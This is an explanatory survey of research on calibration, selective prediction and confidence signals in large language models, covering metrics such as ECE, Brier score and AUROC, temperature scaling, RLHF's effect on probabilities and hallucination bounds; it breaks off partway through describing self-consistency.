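# Calibration, selective prediction and stated confidence in large language models: research from 2020 to 2023

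## What makes a language model's confidence reliable?

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of their answers are false, but these often sound as fluent as the true ones. A reader who cannot check an answer would benefit from a number that shows how likely it is to be correct. A confidence signal is any number that a researcher takes from a model for this purpose.

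Statisticians call a forecaster calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster predicts. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. This can only be checked over many days, because a single day can't show whether the forecast was right. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers applied this standard from forecasting to language models, using several measures of confidence: the probabilities a model computes while it writes, the agreement among its repeated answers, its judgement of an answer it has already given, and the confidence it states in words.

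### How a model assigns probabilities

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, the OpenAI model on which much of the early work ran, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. At each step the network computes a score, the logit $z_k$, for every token $k$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

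$T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even, and lower ones concentrate them on the most probable tokens. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the process. Sampling can therefore produce different answers to the same question.

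The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

For a multiple-choice question that the model answers with a single letter, the answer probability is the probability of that letter.

The reliability of a language model's confidence depends partly on how the model was trained. A base model has learned only to predict text. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates the standard result that the expected loss reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. This training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards real frequencies.

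Most people use a different sort of model, one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the procedure for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. People compared the model's outputs, and further training used their preferences as a reward, without changing the architecture. This reward does not require that answers given a probability of 0.8 be right 80% of the time.

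### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other confidence level. Calibration depends on the set of questions, so a model may be well calibrated on trivia and badly calibrated on arithmetic. It can't be checked exactly from a finite sample, because confidence varies continuously and few answers share the same value. Researchers therefore group answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots these two values against each other, and a calibrated model's points follow the diagonal.

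Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ answers in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf the average confidence. Zero is the best value. The result depends somewhat on how one draws the bins.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

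$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that a calibrated model does not generally score zero, because the score also depends on how well the model's confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

That separation is called discrimination, and its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Take one correct and one incorrect answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

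$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6, and three in each group are correct. Accuracy is 0.6 in both groups, so the confidence of the second group matches its accuracy and that of the first is 0.3 too high. The first group holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. For AUROC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in six pairs and the lower in six, and the other twelve are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (6 + 6) / 24 = 0.5. The squared errors sum to 2.85, so the Brier score is 2.85 / 10 = 0.285.

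If the model instead gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.6, ECE drops to 0 because six of the ten are correct, and the Brier score improves to 0.24. AUROC stays at 0.5 because all the answers now have the same confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence still doesn't help a person decide which of the ten answers to believe.

The opposite failure is just as easy to build. Let the six correct answers have confidence 0.9 and the four wrong ones 0.8.

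| Confidence on ten answers, six of them correct | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9 and five at 0.6, three correct in each group | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.285 |
| All ten at 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| The six correct at 0.9, the four wrong at 0.8 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.262 |

In the last row, a cut-off at 0.85 would separate correct answers from incorrect ones without a mistake, but the stated confidence is misleading because every answer rated 0.8 is wrong. Calibration and discrimination are separate properties, and a method can improve one while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between relative confidence, which only needs to rank answers correctly, and absolute confidence, which has to match real accuracy. A good ranking can be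 enough for a system that declines the questions it is least certain about, but a doctor who reads "80%" needs the number to be accurate.

The table also shows that a Brier score is hard to interpret alone, because two models with similar scores may have quite different faults. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, plus a constant that depends only on the overall accuracy. At 60% accuracy the constant is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The first row has a penalty of 0.045 and no credit. The last row has a penalty of 0.262 and a credit of 0.24 that nearly cancels it.

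Some miscalibration is cheap to repair. Guo and colleagues studied classifiers of images and documents, and found that the large networks of their day were more accurate than older ones but typically overconfident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, uses the $T$ of the softmax formula. One takes a set of questions with known answers, keeps the network fixed, and picks the single temperature that minimises the negative log-probability of the correct answers. The confidence in the predicted class becomes

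$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, this cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. Accuracy did not change, and could not have, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one the largest. (In sampling, by contrast, the temperature does alter which answers the model gives.)

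Temperature scaling has limits. Suppose the ten answers in the first row came from questions with two options. A temperature of 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.6 into 0.55, and ECE falls from 0.15 to about 0.10. No single temperature can move both groups to 0.6. AUROC remains 0.5 because, with two options, the order of the confidences never changes. With more options, the order between questions can shift a little, but the method is not designed to improve discrimination. Guo and colleagues also assumed that the fitting and test questions come from the same distribution. A general-purpose language model receives many kinds of questions, and a temperature that suits one kind may not suit another.

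### Why free text is harder than classification

Classes exclude one another: a picture that belongs to class 17 does not also belong to class 29. Sentences are different, and Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate the consequence with a question about the capital of France. A model puts probability 0.5 on "Paris", 0.4 on "It's Paris" and 0.1 on "London". Read as three separate answers, the distribution looks undecided, and the best answer seems no safer than a coin toss. Yet the first two mean the same, and the model has placed 0.9 on Paris. The quantity of interest is the probability of a meaning $c$, summed over all the strings that express it:

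$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads, falls from 0.94 over the strings to 0.33 over the meanings. The difference is uncertainty about wording, which doesn't matter to the person asking the question. Lin and colleagues had argued more generally a year earlier that GPT-3's token probabilities express uncertainty over ways of making a claim. If a claim has many paraphrases, each may get a low probability even when the model is confident in the claim. One can sometimes add up the probabilities of the paraphrases for a short answer, but a complex claim has far too many, and it is hard to define which phrasings count.

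A language model divides its probability among different wordings of an answer, which can change the option it ranks highest. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) examines the common practice of answering multiple-choice questions by picking the option whose text has the highest probability. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". The model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is a fine answer but not on the list, so "whirlpool bath" may end up with less probability than "puddle". The paper's correction divides each option's probability given the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, to remove the penalty for rare wording. With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%.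 It also lowered accuracy on the easy part of another science set, ARC, from 73.5% to 63.3%, so rare wording cannot be the only cause of wrong answers.

According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), splitting probability between different wordings of the same answer cannot change which option the model chooses as long as the probability on strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. If those options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25 and the other 0.20 is on outside strings, the first option is still chosen whatever those strings mean. Its proper confidence does depend on their meaning, and would be 0.75 if they were all paraphrases of the first option and 0.55 if none were.

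Length also distorts an answer's probability. An answer of ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.35, and a longer wording of the same answer has a lower one. Many researchers correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is 0.9. Kuhn and colleagues note that this normalisation has worked empirically but has little theoretical justification. Researchers who use it assume that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes roughly true. They also cannot list every possible answer and sort the list by meaning, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. In practice they sample a few answers and estimate from those.

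For some years it was unclear whether a model's confidence over meanings would be calibrated, because training scores only tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of when it should be. A model might put 70% of its probability on one meaning for a certain group of questions but be right on only 60% of them. Taking a little weight off the leading meaning whenever it stands at 70% would then lower the training loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this type can lower the loss. They also conjecture, with partial proofs, that training finds the improvements that are easy to learn, and that these adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up at each meaning.

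The theory's guarantee of calibration does not cover RLHF and related methods, because they do not minimise this loss. Chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, may also break calibration, because the final answer is not settled at the start. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with about 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers per question. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the small ones. Many instruction-trained models were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but too few of the samples agreed on it.

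One comparison comes close to isolating the effect of preference training. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between answers. This comparison covers only one model family at one size, but it agrees with the wider pattern. Lin and colleagues' objection still holds for the probability of any one string, but newer results show that a base model's distribution over many strings can carry usable information about the claim.

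### Contextual calibration is something else

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "calibration" in a second sense. The paper studies few-shot prompts, which show a model some solved examples before the question. Reordering four examples in a prompt for judging film reviews could move a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model was biased towards labels that appeared often or near the end of the prompt, and towards words common in its training data.

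Contextual calibration measures a sentiment prompt's bias toward one label by replacing the review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The method then divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for empty inputs like "N/A", and picks the label with the highest result. With these figures, a review that GPT-3 scores as 60% positive is classified as negative, because 60% is less than the 61.8% it gives "Positive" without a review.

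Zhao and colleagues' procedure raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Because it uses no correct answers, it provides no way to check whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They compare it to zeroing a weighing scale, and state in a footnote that their goal is distinct from calibration in the statistical sense. Their findings are still relevant to statistical calibration, because if the order of the examples in the prompt changes the model's probabilities, any confidence measure based on those probabilities depends on the prompt as well as the model.

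### The lines of work, 2020 to 2023

- 2020: Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, compared the class probabilities of BERT and RoBERTa, two models for classifying text, with their accuracy.
- 2020: Work on selective prediction applied confidence thresholds to question answering, so that a system answers some questions and declines others.
- 2021: Researchers extended the study of answer probabilities to models that write out their answers.
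- 2022: Self-consistency took the most common of several sampled answers, whose share of the samples can serve as confidence.
- 2022: Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words or numbers.
- 2022: *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced P(True), the probability a model gives to its own proposed answer being true, and P(IK), a trained prediction from the question alone that the model knows the answer.
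- 2023: Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning before it measures their spread.
- 2023: Several groups asked models for their confidence in the prompt, without any special training.
- 2023: Others tested whether models recognise questions to which nobody knows the answer.

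## Do a model's own probabilities match how often it is right?

Researchers reached different answers, partly because the models they tested differed and partly because they posed questions and counted errors in different ways.

### Classifiers and text generators in 2020

Desai and Durrett studied the simplest case, models that choose among fixed classes. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, each with about 110 million parameters, on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and which of four sentences best continues a description. On new examples from the same datasets, both models were close to calibrated, with an ECE between 1.8% and 2.7%.

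ECE rose to between 3.6% and 12.6% under distribution shift, when Desai and Durrett tested the models on a second dataset for each task. The hardest shift was from SWAG, the set of sentence continuations, to HellaSWAG, a similar set whose questions exploit known weaknesses of such models. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 82% to 42%, and its confidence did not fall far enough to match. Even so, two older networks without pre-training had much larger calibration errors on HellaSWAG, about 20% and 40%.

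Desai and Durrett then tried to improve calibration with temperature scaling, fitted on the original dataset, and with label smoothing. Label smoothing changes the training target so that the correct option has a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, and the remaining 0.1 is spread over the other options.

| RoBERTa trained on SWAG | ECE on SWAG | ECE on HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.76% | 11.93% |
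| Ordinary training, then temperature scaling | 0.76% | 11.22% |
| Label smoothing | 8.81% | 2.14% |
| Label smoothing, then temperature scaling | 11.40% | 2.23% |

Temperature scaling barely helped on HellaSWAG because the best temperature was 2.77 for that dataset and 1.10 for SWAG. Label smoothing lowers confidence on all questions alike, which helps when accuracy is 42% but hurts when it is 82%. Neither method detects when the questions have become harder.

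*Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) compared larger and smaller versions of these classifiers. The larger ones were better calibrated under distribution shift but, with one exception, slightly worse calibrated on data similar to their training data.

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, turned to models that write out their answers, and found T5, BART and GPT-2 all poorly calibrated. Most of their experiments used UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with further training on question answering, at a size of 3 billion parameters. The prompt listed the options. The researchers then computed the probability of each option's full text and rescaled the results so that the options $\mathcal{I}$ of a question added up to 1:

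$$P_N(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(Y \mid X)}{\sum_{Y' \in \mathcal{I}} P(Y' \mid X)}$$

Most of the model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, whether or not its answer was correct. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, it assigned a probability of 1.00 to respiration and 0.00 to photosynthesis, the correct answer.

On a mix of multiple-choice datasets, UnifiedQA was right 76.9% of the time and had an ECE of 9.5%. On MMLU, a much harder collection of exam questions, its accuracy was 43.7% and its ECE 22.2%. The MMLU result is worse than it looks because Jiang and colleagues computed ECE over every option, including the ones the model rejected, while most researchers count only the chosen answer. A model that gave its choice a probability of 1 on every four-option question and was right 43.7% of the time would have an ECE of 56% over chosen answers but only 28% over all options, because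 most of the rejected options are wrong. UnifiedQA's ECE on MMLU was therefore not far below that of a model that is always certain.

The group's repairs worked quite well. They first fine-tuned the model with a margin loss, which penalises it unless the correct option scores higher than each wrong one by a set amount. On top of that, they tried temperature scaling, paraphrasing and retrieval. For paraphrasing, they translated each option into German and back to get other wordings, then added up the probabilities. In one question, the correct answer "devoted" had a probability of 0.04, while its paraphrase "dedicated" had 0.94. For retrieval, they added the opening sentences of a relevant Wikipedia article to the question.

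| UnifiedQA, 3 billion parameters | ECE on mixed datasets | ECE on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.5% | 22.2% |
| Margin fine-tuning | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Margin fine-tuning and temperature scaling | 4.9% | 7.5% |
| Margin fine-tuning and paraphrasing | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Margin fine-tuning and retrieval | 5.1% | 13.0% |
| All of these together | 4.4% | 7.9% |

On MMLU, fine-tuning reduced ECE by 7.8 points and a single fitted temperature reduced it by another 6.9, but adding paraphrases and retrieval brought no further improvement. Paraphrasing helped mainly on short questions, and less than one might expect if wording were the main problem. For questions whose answer is a phrase in a given passage, the best method only reduced ECE from 11.4% to 10.3%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the candidate phrases, which a program picked out of the passage, are harder to calibrate than options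 written by people.

They also ran into the same problem as Desai and Durrett. The temperature they fitted on one group of datasets was 1.35, but the ideal value for the test datasets was 1.13, so the repaired model was somewhat underconfident. Larger models were better calibrated here, the reverse of what Guo and colleagues had seen in image classifiers. Before any repair, the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA had an ECE of 6.7% on the mixed datasets and 17.5% on MMLU.

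### GPT-3 on exam questions

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, labelled A to D. They tested GPT-3 as a base model, without further training, and used the probabilities it gave the four letters as its confidence. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, answered 43.9% of the questions correctly with five solved examples in the prompt and about 37.7% with none. The smaller versions scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

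Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3's average confidence in a subject differed from its accuracy there by as much as 24 percentage points, and the correlation between the two across subjects was 0.63. With examples, the largest gap shrank to 14 points and the correlation rose to 0.81. GPT-3 was very confident in some of its mistakes. Asked how many chromosomes a human body cell contains, it chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The right answer is 46, and 23 is the number of pairs. Many of its other confident mistakes were also right answers to slightly different questions.

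Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was uncalibrated. The evidence supports this for prompts without examples but is weaker for prompts with them. The smallest subjects have only about 100 questions, so luck alone can easily shift the measured accuracy by ten points. Among 57 subjects, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a few gaps of that size between confidence and accuracy. Chance may partly explain a gap of 14 points, but a gap of 24 points is too large to explain this way. Averages by subject can also hide errors, since overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others.

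Later work on larger collections of tasks was more encouraging. BIG-bench is a suite of varied tasks from many research groups, and its creators found in 2022 that calibration improved as models grew. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had also reported promising calibration on MMLU for its model Gopher. According to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the Gopher result led Anthropic's researchers to experiment with the format of multiple-choice questions.

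### Lettered options and larger models

The Anthropic study used four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question and its answer options, labelled with letters in brackets, and ended with "Answer:". The researchers then read off the probability the model assigned to each letter. They did this for all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench and for MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and QuALITY (reading long passages).

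In this format the largest models were well calibrated on all of these sets. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and improved further when the prompt contained five solved examples. Accuracy and calibration showed no clear relation across the BIG-bench tasks, and the larger models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, which was difficult for them.

The lettered format avoids two problems with free text. The model sees all the options before it answers, so it doesn't have to split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Each option is also a single token, so length and rare wording have no effect. BIG-bench's default format, which scores the text of each option, gave worse calibration with the same models. Jiang and colleagues also showed the model the options but scored their full text, which may explain part of the gap between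 their results and Anthropic's. This can't explain GPT-3's poor calibration on MMLU, because Hendrycks and colleagues scored letters. Size can't explain it either, because GPT-3 had more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's largest model. However, the two groups measured calibration differently. Anthropic's researchers pooled all subjects before binning the answers, which can make a model that is overconfident in law and underconfident in history look calibrated.

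Evidence on the number of examples in the prompt is more mixed. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022), GPT-3 was 5.8 percentage points less accurate with two examples than with 64, but better calibrated. Perhaps the first few examples help by making the format clear and further ones add little, but neither paper tests this. GPT-3's calibration was about the same wherever the examples came from, while a BERT-based system with task-specific training became overconfident under distribution shift.

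*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) repeated this comparison with newer models on practice material for the United States medical licensing exam. Among answers to which the model assigned an average probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 55%. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, which would fit the BIG-bench and Anthropic results, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than size.

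### "None of the above"

Good calibration on multiple-choice questions shows that a model can compare the given answers, but not that it can judge whether any one of them is right. A person who knows nothing about the third US president may still rule out two of three names and assign a reasonable probability to the remaining one.

To separate these abilities, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". The new option is correct whenever the old one was, so on MMLU a model should choose option D about as often as before. But accuracy dropped sharply and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model gave the new option too little probability, and including five or twenty solved examples in the prompt did not fix this.

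Some questions ask for the best of several imperfect options, and they become ambiguous or impossible if "none of the above" replaces the best one. The researchers judged that the change makes sense for the vast majority of MMLU questions, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain a large drop. A more serious alternative is a bias against the phrase itself. In exams "none of the above" is often a filler, and a base model trained on many exams could have learned to avoid it. The drop would then come partly from that bias and partly from an inability to reject every option.

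The Anthropic researchers got better results by showing the model one proposed answer at a time, either the correct option or a random wrong one, and asking whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. P(True) is based on the same question, but the proposed answer comes from the model itself.

All of these results depend on the question format, which limits what one can conclude from them. The same model, asked about the same facts, can look calibrated with lettered options but miscalibrated when one of those options is "none of the above".

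### What RLHF does to the probabilities

Most of the models above were base models, without RLHF. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* briefly tested a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities seemed very poorly calibrated, but dividing its logits by the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed this in three separate evaluations.

The same temperature worked on all three datasets, which suggests that RLHF had made the model's distributions more extreme in a consistent way while preserving much of the information in them. Fitting a separate temperature to each dataset would have been less informative, because it could have masked many different faults. Anthropic had noticed a similar pattern in earlier tests for gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. The researchers warned that more intensive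 reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

In 2023, OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 before and after post-training, using part of MMLU. The pre-trained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was clearly worse after post-training.

Outside researchers could not repeat this comparison because they had no access to the GPT-4 base model. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for the same effect in Meta's Llama-2-70B, which Meta had released in both a base version and a chat version trained with RLHF. On trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA, the chat version's probabilities were generally worse calibrated. They also generally scored worse on a measure of how accurate the model is when it answers only the questions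 it is most confident about. That measure reflects accuracy as well as discrimination, so the result does not show whether RLHF made the model worse at ranking its answers by confidence.

Temperature scaling did less for this chat model than it had done for Anthropic's. On trivia it reduced the calibration error from 15.1% to 12.4%, on science questions from 26.6% to 18.9%, and on TruthfulQA from 40.5% to 36.1%. The method of measurement could explain some of the difference. For these figures Tian and colleagues did not read the probabilities from the model directly. They sampled ten answers per question and took the share of the most common one as the confidence. If all ten samples agree, the estimate is exactly 1, and no temperature can lower it. TruthfulQA has a further difficulty: its questions invite popular misconceptions, so a model's most probable answer is often false, and rescaling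 can't move another answer into first place. (The paper's main subject is the confidence that such models state in words or numbers, which was often the better guide.)

### Why a temperature might undo RLHF

A short calculation gives one possible reason for Anthropic's result. RLHF commonly maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability after training, $r(y)$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

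$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution and the old one. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Now define a third distribution, which multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

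$Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and putting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive. The objective is therefore highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

What this does to calibration depends on the reward. Suppose that the reward rises with the logarithm of the starting probability, so that $r(y) = a \log \pi_0(y) + b$ for some positive $a$. Then

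$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + a/\beta}$$

Training has raised every probability to the power $1 + a/\beta$ and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ raises the probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales them, so a temperature of $1 + a/\beta$ restores the starting distribution exactly. If the base model was calibrated, this also restores its calibration.

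When probabilities are raised to the power of 2.5, which corresponds to Anthropic's temperature, and rescaled to sum to 1, a 0.6/0.4 split between two options becomes about 0.73/0.27, and a 0.8/0.2 split becomes about 0.97/0.03. If the base model was calibrated, answers the trained model gives with 97% confidence are still right only 80% of the time.

The assumption about the reward is illustrative, and none of these studies measured how reward varies with the starting probability. It could be roughly true if raters tend to prefer answers to which the base model already gives high probability, for instance because those answers are more often correct. Training also may not reach the optimum in practice.

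Other rewards would distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot correct. Suppose raters favour a feature unrelated to the starting probability, such as an assured tone, and this triples the weight of one of two answers. An answer that began at 0.6 would rise to about 0.82, while one that began at 0.4 would rise to about 0.67 and overtake the other, and no positive temperature could restore the original order. Anthropic's result is what one would expect if its reward was closer to the kind whose effects a temperature adjustment can correct, but it covers one family of models and three evaluations.

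### Calibrated models still produce falsehoods

A base model that is calibrated before RLHF can still make things up. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that a model that predicts text well should produce false statements at a certain rate, even under ideal conditions. They grant that any model that gives every string some probability will occasionally write something false, and they calculate how often.

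The argument concerns facts that nobody can infer from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. $U$ is the set of statements that do not appear in the training text, and $p(U)$, the missing mass, is their total probability in the real world. A calibrated model must assign these statements a total probability close to $p(U)$. But the training text doesn't show which of them are true, and far more are false than true.

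Suppose 10% of what people write consists of birthdays missing from the training text. A calibrated model then puts about 10% of its probability on birthdays it has never seen. Each person has 365 possible birthdays, so only 1/365 of that probability falls on the correct date, and false birthdays make up about 9.97% of the model's output.

*Innovation* (2026) restates the result in general form: the rate of false statements must equal the missing mass, up to an error term. The two main assumptions are that true statements are rare among the possible ones and that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala also consider a weaker version of the second assumption, in which these probabilities can differ by a limited factor. Without a further assumption about how probabilities are distributed, the error term grows with the size of the training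 text until the bound no longer limits the rate of false statements.

The result is therefore strongest for arbitrary details and applies little to arithmetic, where a model can work out an answer it has not seen. It also does not apply to uncalibrated models. For example, a model that only repeated sentences from an error-free training text would never write a falsehood, but it would give no probability to true statements it had not seen.

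Calibration in this theorem is also compatible with an honest confidence signal. The model in the example gives each date a probability of 1/365 and is right once in 365 times, so it is perfectly calibrated. The falsehood arises because the software draws one date and prints it as a plain sentence, without the 1/365. A reader who saw that number would know not to rely on the date.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

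The 2025 evaluations by Nakkiran and colleagues largely confirmed the contrast between base models and models with preference training. They also found that small base models were well calibrated, which departs from Anthropic's earlier finding that calibration improves with size, though they sampled free-text answers and Anthropic had scored answer letters. Researchers have also begun to use the base model to correct the confidence of the post-trained model. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to do this without changing the model's parameters.

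Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the studies of 2020 to 2023 hardly examined which token probabilities to use in that case. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, using three sets of mathematical word problems. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, all trained further after pretraining. For each response, they averaged the token probabilities over the final answer alone and, separately, over the whole response, including the reasoning.

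Estimates based on the final answer alone were badly overconfident. Averages over the whole response had a lower ECE for every combination of model and dataset, although in some cases the difference was within the margin of error. This is because each token's probability depends on all the preceding text. If a model makes a mistake early in a calculation and carries the wrong number to the end, the final answer is almost certain given what it has already written. Any sign of doubt is more likely to appear at the mistake itself.

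Averaging makes that sign faint. If 99 tokens in a 100-token response have a probability of 0.99 and one, at the slip, has 0.5, the geometric mean is about 0.983, compared with 0.99 for a response without the slip. Ma and colleagues found small differences of this sort between right and wrong responses, consistently enough to be useful. But an average of token probabilities is not an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. An average of 0.98 may go with an accuracy of 95% on easy problems and 60% on hard ones, so the good match on these datasets may not extend to others.

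Researchers also measured confidence with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model several times with random parts of the network switched off. They kept the reasoning fixed and looked only at the final answer. The probabilities of that answer varied between runs even when the answer stayed the same, revealing uncertainty that the printed answer did not show. The method needs access to the network and several extra passes through it, so a user of a commercial model cannot apply it.

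Ma and colleagues fitted two kinds of curve that convert a raw score into a probability of being correct. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls as the score rises. Both greatly reduced calibration error on the dataset that supplied the examples, and isotonic regression often needed only 50 examples. Results were uneven when the curves were applied to other datasets or models. A curve fitted on one dataset could work on a second, even though a curve fitted on the second failed on the first. Similarly, the temperature that suited SWAG in 2020 did not suit HellaSWAG.

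## Does agreement among repeated answers show that an answer is right?

Many commercial models return only text, without token probabilities. A user can still ask such a model the same question several times, with random sampling, and check whether the answers agree. The methods in this section assume, often but not always correctly, that a model repeats what it has learned well and gives varying answers when it has learned little.

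### Voting among chains of reasoning

The best-known of these methods began as a way to raise accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used prompts with worked examples, which lead a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Greedy decoding produces one chain of reasoning and one answer. Self-consistency replaces it with three steps:

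1. Sample several chains of reasoning for the same question. Wang and colleagues used 40, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7.
2. Extract the final answer from each, for example the number after "The answer is".
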